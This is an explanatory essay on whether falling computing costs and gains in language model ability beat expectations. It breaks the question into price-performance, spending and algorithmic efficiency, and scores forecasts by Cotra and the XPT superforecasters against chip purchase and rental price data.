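# Have falling computing costs and the growth of language model abilities outpaced expectations?

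## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, write software and do other work. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Training one takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps on specialised chips, and models trained with more arithmetic have generally been better. People therefore often tell the history of language models and the history of computer prices as a single story.

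The claim is usually that computing power has become exponentially cheaper, and that AI is therefore further along than forecasters predicted. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has published technology forecasts for decades, made this claim on the American radio programme Science Friday. He recalled a Stanford conference where people guessed, on average, that the AI he had forecast would take a hundred years to arrive, while he guessed thirty. He said he based his guess on a graph of how much calculation a dollar buys, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A more recent essay, *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, describes both rising ability and falling prices, and reports that the cost of one correct answer on a very hard science exam fell from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. Some research writing describes the surprise without mentioning prices, such as *The AI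 Risk Spectrum* (2025), which states that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

Kurzweil's graph shows the price of a calculation, while the exam figure is the price of an answer. The price of an answer can fall even when chip prices stay the same, because a newer model may need far fewer calculations to find the answer. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* compares the two and reports that AI is getting cheaper faster than computing did, which could not happen if they were the same quantity.

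So the claim needs splitting before anyone can test it. It contains at least four:

- Computing got cheaper faster than expected.
- Developers increased the amount of computing they used faster than expected.
- Developers learned to use computing efficiently faster than expected.
- Models became more able faster than expected.

Any of these four statements can be true while the others are false. A developer that doubles its budget can train with twice the computing even if chip prices don't change, and a forecaster can be right about chips and badly wrong about what the models will do. The "therefore" in the common version adds the claim that cheaper computing produced the ability, which would need separate evidence even if all four statements were true.

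### The quantities

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all the work of training a model. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. (Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the count and the rate, so it pays to check which they mean.)

Price-performance is the computing power one dollar buys, measured either in FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price or in FLOP per dollar spent. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed result. If this year's methods reach last year's result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Despite the name, the saving can also come from better training data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats the two measures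 as successive steps, with price-performance converting dollars into operations and algorithmic efficiency converting operations into performance.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. An early version appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who were then at the AI company OpenAI. They asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up the models of 2012 until they could do the same things. Over those years, training compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold, and methods had become 25 times as efficient on an image-recognition task. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, but warned that this was more speculative than the rest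 of their paper.

The definition of effective compute relies on a counterfactual, which later writers have had to specify. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the increase as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. For example, if the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

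Nobody can run that experiment at full size, and a single figure for effective compute leaves out a good deal. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists the gaps. An innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a huge one. Progress may also be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at creating new ones, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two. *GATE* still uses the concept as a useful enough abstraction. That seems fair, provided one remembers that researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency, whereas developers can count training compute. The inference is very uncertain. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a range of 2× to 50× around its best guess for yearly efficiency growth.

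### How the factors multiply

With these definitions, growth in effective compute breaks into four parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in run length × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The first three multiply together to give training compute. Spending on chips, in dollars, times FLOP/s per dollar gives the speed of the whole cluster, and multiplying that by the length of the training run in seconds gives training compute in FLOP. "Spending" therefore has to mean the purchase price of the hardware. The bill for renting the chips during the run already increases with the run's length, so using it would count run length twice. The identity also assumes that chips work at a constant share of their top speed. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, that share rose only slightly from year to year.

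In an invented example, a developer doubles its spending on chips in one year, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, training runs stay the same length, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 9 (2 × 1.5 × 1 × 3).

We can use logarithms to calculate how much of that ninefold growth comes from cheaper hardware. The factors multiply, so their percentage increases don't add up to the total: 100%, 50% and 200% make 350%, but the true increase is 800%. The logarithms of the four factors, however, sum to the logarithm of their product, so each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by that sum. Epoch AI uses the same method to divide the growth of training compute among its causes.

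| Factor | Yearly multiple (invented) | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 0.301 | 32% |
| Price-performance | 1.5 | 0.176 | 18% |
| Run length | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 0.477 | 50% |
| Effective compute | 9 | 0.954 | 100% |

Cheaper hardware accounts for under a fifth of the total, and the invented figure used for it is, if anything, too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price-performance improves by about 1.3× a year and algorithmic efficiency by about 3×.

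A small share can still matter. Without any hardware improvement, the developer in the example would have 6× growth a year and reach 216 times the starting point after three years, compared with 729 times with improving chips. The shares also don't establish what caused the growth. Companies may well have decided to spend so much only because computing had become cheap enough to make large models worth trying, in which case some of the credit for spending belongs to hardware prices. Showing this would require separate evidence about why companies spent what they did.

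Researchers report some growth rates as yearly factors and others as doubling times. To convert, divide 12 by the doubling time in months and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency on their image task doubled every 16 months. Since 12 ÷ 16 is 0.75, the yearly factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* converts this to a halving time of 6 months for the compute needed, which is consistent with the formula, since 12 ÷ 6 is 2 and 2² is 4. Over five years, the slower rate gives a factor of about 13 and the faster one a factor of 1,024.

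### Three meanings of "expected"

All four claims end with "than expected", and people use the word for at least three things.

An expectation can be a forecast that somebody wrote down in advance. METR's pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a good example, with a quantity, a threshold and a deadline. It asked whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. Even so, someone will have to judge when two very different models have "the same performance". The survey left this to a hypothetical panel of experts, and METR saw signs that some participants had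 understood the concepts differently.

"Expected" can also mean in line with a past trend, in which case the forecast comes from fitting a line to past data and extending it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on one common scale of ability, includes such a test. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. A great advantage of this method is that anyone with the data can repeat it. Its weakness is that the analyst picks the line, often after seeing how things turned out. When Epoch AI measured the growth in chip speed from 2018 onwards, it got about 1.4× a year, and when it started one year earlier, it got 1.6×. Over five years, those rates compound to roughly 5× and 10×, so an analyst who wants to show that progress beat the trend has some room to do so by choosing the starting year.

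Most often, though, "expected" refers to an impression that somebody remembers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, said of AI in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), "It's progressed even faster than I thought." There is no reason to doubt him, but he didn't give a figure for his earlier expectation or say when he held it, so it can't be compared with the outcome. Memory can also mislead in both directions. People who know the outcome may persuade themselves that they saw it coming, and they may also remember the one shock and forget the products that arrived late. By contrast, the 352 experts whom Alexander discusses in *Through a Glass Darkly* gave their predictions in Katja Grace's 2016 survey, and their answers can still be checked.

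Only written forecasts and extrapolated trends can be scored. The verdict depends on which forecast is used, so two sources can reach different conclusions and both be right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites forecasters from 2021 whose numbers were too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI's performance on real work inside companies falls short of some much bolder forecasts.

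### Scoring a forecast

The forecaster and the scorer must agree on what the outcome means before a forecast is scored. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) lists conditions that a forecast date must meet, including an operational target, comparable observations, and an allowance for changes in the measuring instrument. A forecast about a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) easily meets the first condition, but it applies only to that benchmark. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

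Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 60% for next year's best score on some test, with a 90% interval from 50% to 75%. She is saying that the score is equally likely to land above or below 60%. On the usual reading of the interval, she is also saying that scores below 50% and above 75% each have a 5% chance. If she makes twenty forecasts like this, about two results should fall outside their intervals. If eight do, her intervals were too narrow. If none ever does, they were probably too wide, since she could avoid every miss by giving a useless interval from 0% to 100%.

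A group's median forecast is the answer of its middle forecaster. It doesn't show how much the members disagree, and on some of METR's questions they disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

Yes-or-no forecasts need another method. One common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If METR's threefold acceleration happens by the deadline, the specialists' 20% forecast scores 0.64 and the superforecasters' 8% scores 0.85. If it does not, the scores are 0.04 and 0.006. Both groups called the event unlikely, and a single outcome could not show that either had been unreasonable.

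A single result above a forecaster's median is also no evidence of anything, because half of all results should land there if the forecaster is good. Five in a row should happen about one time in 32, and ten in a row about one time in 1,000. A result above the top of a 90% interval is stronger evidence, since it should happen one time in 20, and three in three tries should happen one time in 8,000. A run of misses in one direction therefore counts for much more than one large surprise. This is also why the contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021 attracts so much attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that true performance on benchmarks such as the mathematics test MATH landed in the far right tail of what forecasters had predicted.

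Those odds assume that the results are independent, which they rarely are in AI. One unusually good model can beat the forecasts on a mathematics test, a law test and a coding test in the same week. Because those three forecast misses have the same cause, they should be counted as closer to one miss than three. A run of misses is therefore more convincing when it spans several years and several kinds of measure.

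Forecasts for the distant future are harder to test because nobody can yet score a predicted date in the 2050s, but their inputs can be scored much sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* scores the inputs to a well-known 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It finds one large error, in algorithmic progress, made worse by smaller ones that "all shared the same direction". Errors in the same direction compound because the identity multiplies the four factors together. If the true yearly multiple for each factor is 20% above its forecast, the yearly multiple for effective compute is about twice its forecast, and after five years effective compute is 38 times the predicted level. If two of the errors had run the other way, all four would have roughly cancelled out.

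## What a dollar of computing power buys

Price-performance is one of the best documented of the four factors behind effective compute, because chip makers publish the speed of their chips and analysts can usually find out roughly what buyers paid. Most of the records are for GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first made for graphics and games that turned out to suit the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia dominates the GPU market.

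In 2022, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the FLOP/s per dollar of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that this measure doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. For 26 models that researchers had used to train notable AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or about 40% growth a year, but the small sample made the interval wider (1.54 to 3.13 years). Epoch suspected that some of the difference came from AI developers choosing better GPUs over time, and preferred the figure of about 2.5 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, so people forecasting AI progress before 2022 had no agreed figure even for the past trend.

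### The record since 2023

The 2022 study gave every GPU equal weight, however few were sold. A newer Epoch AI series covering 24 AI chips weights each chip by the money spent on it. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the chips sold by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

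Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) to its Blackwell generation (here the GB200 and GB300). The averages below come from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
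|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

In this series, computing power per dollar barely changes for any individual chip. The H100 goes from 0.80 to 1.00 over three years because of small price cuts and inflation, and every other chip keeps a single price throughout. Nearly all the growth in the average therefore comes from changes in which chips people bought. A GB200 offers 1.76 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 offers 2.33 times as much, so the average climbed as buyers switched. Most had switched by the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose by only 2%.

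Part of the climb came from a drop in sales of Nvidia's H20 rather than from better chips. The H20, which Nvidia had cut down to satisfy US export rules for China, scores only 0.32. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in the first quarter of 2025, but two quarters later its sales had almost stopped. The average rose by 42% between those quarters, but would have risen by 30% without the H20.

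### Whether progress has sped up

The drop in estimated doubling time from 2.46 years to 1.7 doesn't establish an acceleration. The 2.46 figure covers all 470 GPUs in the older study, and a fairer comparison is with its estimate of 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning. The older interval for those 26, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the new estimate, and the new interval, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes the old one. The new interval barely overlaps with the one for all 470 GPUs, but many of those are gaming cards and the two studies measured performance differently, which weakens the evidence for an acceleration.

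The new interval is probably also too narrow. The analysts calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 12 quarters, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so they provide less information than 12 independent observations would. The estimate is effectively based on little more than one change of chip generation.

Two valid ways of averaging the same 12 quarterly figures also give different growth rates. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, the same as the 2022 rate for machine-learning GPUs. A trend line fitted to every quarter gives 49% a year, because the long flat stretch followed by a steep climb makes the line steeper.

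One longer comparison, from Epoch AI, uses the newer measure. It found that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over the nine years between the two chips, that is a doubling about every 1.7 years. A trend based on two chips is crude, but this one suggests that the recent rate differs from the older one only because it is measured differently.

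### Ratings, precision and in-house chips

All these figures use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, which real workloads rarely reach. Actual speed depends on the software, the model, the chip's memory and the network between chips. If chips always ran at 40% of their rated speed, actual speed would still improve at the same rate as rated speed. The trend is misleading only if that percentage changes, for example because one part of the chip improves much more slowly than the rest.

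The number of operations a dollar buys depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic less exact but faster. The 2022 study used 32-bit operations. The newer series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 may therefore get twice as many operations for a dollar without any change in the series. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database counts computing power in 8-bit operations because developers now widely use that format to run models, and the major AI companies also use it to train them.

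Counting every drop in precision as progress gives much faster rates. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke of a 25-fold improvement in GPUs every five years, a doubling time of about 1.1 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026), argues that this figure compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones, and that developers cannot keep halving the number of bits. The paper estimates that Huang's rate is nearly double the true rate of progress.

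Their own study covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and treats each precision separately. Speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. Release prices also rose, doubling about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. At 16 bits, speed doubled 0.70 times a year and price 0.20 times, so speed per dollar doubled 0.50 times a year, or once every 2.0 years. The same calculation gives 2.5 years at 32 bits. These figures are rough because the price and speed trends may not cover exactly the same chips, but they are very close to the 2.07 and 2.46 years that Epoch AI found in 2022 with different data.

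The newer series has no market price for the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so the analysts used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That figure leaves out any markup Google or Amazon would charge, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, far above anything from Nvidia. These two chips made up only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 but raised the overall average by about 7%. If in-house chips take a larger share, the average will rise even if no outside customer can buy computing at that price.

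The purchase price also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes about a related series. Leaving out electricity probably doesn't exaggerate the progress, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt had improved faster than performance per dollar.

### The memory bottleneck

Memory has improved much more slowly than computing speed. A GPU stores a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them before calculating with them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size of this memory and its bandwidth, the speed at which data moves to and from the processor, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, 16-bit computing speed grows about 127-fold in a decade, while memory size and bandwidth grow only about 8-fold.

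Prices also rose, so the gain per dollar is even smaller. Memory and bandwidth grew by about 0.30 doublings a year and release prices by 0.20, so memory and bandwidth per dollar doubled only once in roughly ten years. The same caution about combining trends applies, but a buyer whose work depended entirely on memory would have seen little of the progress in the headline figures.

For example, suppose a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes and a chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. The model writes text one token (a short piece of a word) at a time, and the chip must read all the parameters for each token. It can do this 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would not raise that limit.

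Companies get round the problem by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user. But the chip must also store intermediate results for all the text so far in each conversation, so it can hold fewer conversations as they get longer. This matters most for AI agents, which build up very long records as they work through a task in many steps. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports from tests of agent workloads that long conversations strain the chip's memory and force operators to move data to slower storage. Memory usually limits training less, because the chip does more arithmetic with each number it fetches, so FLOP/s is a better guide to the cost of training a model than to the cost of running one.

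*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) responds to this with an Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November. (Inference means running a trained model.) The index compares chips by their memory and how quickly they communicate with one another, as well as by FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agent work per unit of raw computing power therefore rose nearly 1.8-fold.

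Li's estimate is compatible with the long-run lag in memory because it covers only one year and includes the links that let many chips work together, while the MIT trends follow single chips over two decades. FLOP/s can therefore overstate the improvement for memory-bound work when memory lags behind, and understate it when a new generation brings better memory and faster connections.

Both of Li's growth rates measure capacity, which grows when companies spend more as well as when prices fall, so neither shows the price trend alone. In the newer price series, quarterly spending on the chips covered rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, about 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power bought each quarter by about 40. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per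 dollar accounts for a quarter of that growth and higher spending for the rest.

### Renting a chip

Many developers rent their chips, and rental prices have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, which the firm checks against transactions, including a few it arranged itself. Contract prices are more informative than advertised ones because most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices.

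SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history that starts in 2023. The last column below converts the midpoint of each range into the time one dollar buys.

| Period | H100 contract price per hour | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | 20 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | 26 |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | 30 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | 35 |
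| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | 34 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | 26 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | 25 |

Within about five months, the price returned to its spring 2024 level. Later readings suggest it stayed high. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 among 36 advertised offers. Neither figure comes from the one-year contract series, so the rise from $2.35 to $2.74 may partly reflect different rental terms.

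Changes within one data set are safer to compare. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and late October 2026, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from the data provider Ornn. SemiAnalysis' ranges had already risen by about that much by April, so most of the increase probably came early in the year. Rents for newer chips rose far more, by 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and so has an interest in showing that chips hold their value, but the other sources also show rents rising.

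The boom does not seem to have raised rental prices for the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices. The median for models released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the group containing the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The newest group's median rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but much of that rise may come from a change in the mix of offers, because the group ranges from a gaming card to Nvidia's most expensive data-centre chips and the listings change every month.

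Most accounts attribute rising prices mainly to demand. SemiAnalysis points to coding agents, image and video generation, and the growing use of openly available models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens has been growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Prices can therefore rise even in a year when capacity multiplies.

Rising memory prices also helped limit the supply of chips to rent. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators then delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer chips to rent. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to a May 2026 finding listed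 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The series showing 49% annual growth ends in December 2025 and excludes the cost of servers, so it does not capture these price increases.

The H100, a chip from 2022, became more expensive to rent even though its successors offer about twice as much computing per dollar. That couldn't happen for long if anyone could buy unlimited Blackwell chips and switch them on the same day. Nobody would pay more for an hour on an H100 than the same work would cost on a newer chip, so H100 rents would fall as the new chips arrived. Before late 2025, most of the market expected rents to fall this way.

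But new chips hold down rents on old ones only if customers can get them. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A company that needed computing in March had to bid for chips that were already running, whatever their age. Some work, including certain kinds of training, still ran most cheaply on H100s. The rent on an old chip depends on how badly people need it now, so it can move differently from the purchase price of a new chip, which depends on what manufacturers can make and the margin they charge.

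The price of computing has therefore fallen much more in the market for new chips than in the rental market. The average dollar spent on new chips bought 2.5 times as much peak performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. A dollar spent on renting an H100 bought only about a quarter more time in April 2026 than in the first half of 2023, and almost 30% less than in October 2025.

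## Forecasts of computing price, spending and training compute

Two sets of forecasts cover the price of computing and the money spent on it around 2025. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Its inputs include how many FLOP a dollar would buy in 2025 and the cost of the largest training run. Superforecasters answered similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar compared the two sets in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and checked them against estimates that Epoch AI had made by 2023.

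### The price of a FLOP

| Forecast or estimate | FLOP per dollar | Price used | Speed counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | Ordinary hourly rent | A third of peak, 16-bit |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | Rent with a large company's discount | Half of peak, 16-bit |
| XPT superforecasters, for the end of 2024 | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | Retail price at release | Rated speed |
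| Epoch AI's 2023 estimate | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | Purchase price | Peak, 32-bit |

The four rows of the table are based on different prices and speeds, so they can't be compared directly. If those differences are ignored, Cotra's first forecast appears about ten times too low, the superforecasters' six times too low, and Cotra's second nearly perfect.

The Epoch AI figure comes from a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which had the best 32-bit price-performance found in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Developers of large models pay much more for their computing. According to *Report on Frontier Model Training*, Nvidia's best gaming card did more arithmetic for machine learning than the chip that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, at a tenth of the price. The more expensive chip had better memory and communicated faster with other chips, although Nvidia's near-monopoly may also explain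 some of the price difference. According to a reply in the discussion of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changes price-performance by a factor of about 15. The reply also warns against multiplying the best card's price-performance by that factor and expecting the answer to match what the largest training runs achieve.

Converting a chip's purchase price into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the chip will run. The Radeon card launched at $999 with a rated speed of about 61 trillion operations a second, so 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar corresponds to a little over two years at full speed. The superforecasters forecast the price of one GFLOPS, a speed of a billion operations a second, which requires a similar assumption to convert. If the two conversions use different lifetimes, the sixfold gap will partly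 reflect that difference.

Cotra's revision was also largely about measurement. Her 2020 forecast started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and doubled every 2.5 years, which made it four times higher by 2025. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she kept the rate and multiplied the starting point by 2.5, by 2.5 again and by 1.5:

- She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, although it was already on its way out. The A100, which came out just after her report, offered two to three times as much computing per dollar.
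- She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, when big companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that developers would get a third of a chip's rated speed, and they had since reached about half.

These corrections multiply to 9.4, which is the whole difference between her two forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, the company discount makes up 41% of the revision, the newer chip another 41% and better utilisation 18%. The discount corrected the price she had assumed, so it isn't evidence of whether computing got cheaper faster than she expected. The newer chip is a mixed case, since she judged that the V100 would have been a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020. Only the gain in utilisation clearly reflects progress she hadn't foreseen.

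### One chip, many prices

How much computing a dollar buys on an H100 depends on the utilisation assumed. Epoch AI gives the chip's peak speed as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, which lies between Cotra's two assumptions, it buys 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives the performance per dollar of buying Google's TPU v6e, which is 5.88 times that of an H100. These figures imply that an H100 costs about $26,000. The rows below for bought chips exclude the cost of electricity and the rest of the server.

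| How the H100 is paid for | FLOP per dollar at peak | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rented at $2.35 an hour (March 2026) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rented at $1.70 an hour (October 2025) | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rented at $2.35, 8-bit arithmetic | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bought and run for two years | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bought and run for four years | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |

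The highest figure is eight times the lowest for the same chip, so someone could make Cotra's 2020 forecast look much better or worse by choosing which figure to use. Her forecast is off by a factor of twelve using the bottom row at peak speed, but only a third too low using the top row at 40%.

A fair score has to use her own definition, which was hourly rent, 16-bit arithmetic and a third of peak speed. At the October 2025 rent, an H100 then gives 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 1.75 times her forecast. Newer chips offered more. If the rent on a GB300 had followed its purchase price, the figure would have been about four times her forecast. So computing did become cheaper than she expected in 2020, by a factor of perhaps two to four, which is much less than the tenfold gap in the first table. (Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would widen the gap somewhat.)

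Her 2022 forecast is harder to score because nobody publishes the discounts that the largest companies get. It was too optimistic for ordinary customers, since an H100 at the October 2025 contract price and half its peak speed gives about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, far below the 3.8 × 10¹⁸ she predicted. It may have been right for Microsoft or Google, because a large discount and a newer chip could together close or even reverse that gap.

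The superforecasters did worse. The question asked for the lowest retail price of a widely used processor, so Epoch AI's gaming card is a reasonable comparison, and it exceeded even their high case of 1.5 × 10¹⁸ nearly threefold. Hadshar quotes one team's explanation that many of its members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices "worse than the already achieved results". The team concluded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. These forecasters were wrong about existing prices, which is a different error from underestimating later progress.

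Cotra also expected the price of computing to fall faster than the superforecasters did, halving every 2.5 years rather than the 4.1 years implied by their medians for 2024 and 2050. The superforecasters argued that progress had slowed since 2010 and might meet physical limits, that a war over Taiwan could raise prices, and that chip designers might shift their focus from raw speed to memory. Cotra thought that chips specialised for AI would bring a one-off gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, partly by devoting fewer resources to communication relative to arithmetic and partly by moving from 16 bits to 8.

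Measured by purchase price, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 to 2.1 years, depending on the series, which is faster than either forecast. This favours Cotra so far, but the 4.1-year forecast is an average up to 2050, and a few fast years can't refute it. Cotra had little confidence in her numbers here. She had interviewed no hardware experts, and of all the estimates in her report she considered these "the most likely to be knowably mistaken".

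### The costliest training run

Forecasts of spending on a single training run differed by a factor of almost thirty. Cotra expected somebody to spend $1 billion on the computing for one run by 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million. For the high case, each superforecaster gave a figure that they thought spending had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median of those figures was $70 million.

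The cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed the median and may have passed the high case, depending on which expenses are counted. Epoch AI's dashboard put it at $40 million, but a reader of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard* pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly confirmed a figure above $100 million. Both figures could be right, because Epoch AI usually counts only energy and the cost of the part of the hardware's working life that a run uses, while a company's own figure may include much more, such as staff and earlier experiments.

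In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost of a training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Steady growth from GPT-4's $40 million to ten times that, $400 million, would put the record at roughly $135 million at the end of 2024, about four times the superforecasters' median and twice their high case. Cotra's $1 billion forecast, by contrast, was at least twice too high, though her conservative figure was much closer. The record still seems to have been below $1 billion a year after her deadline.

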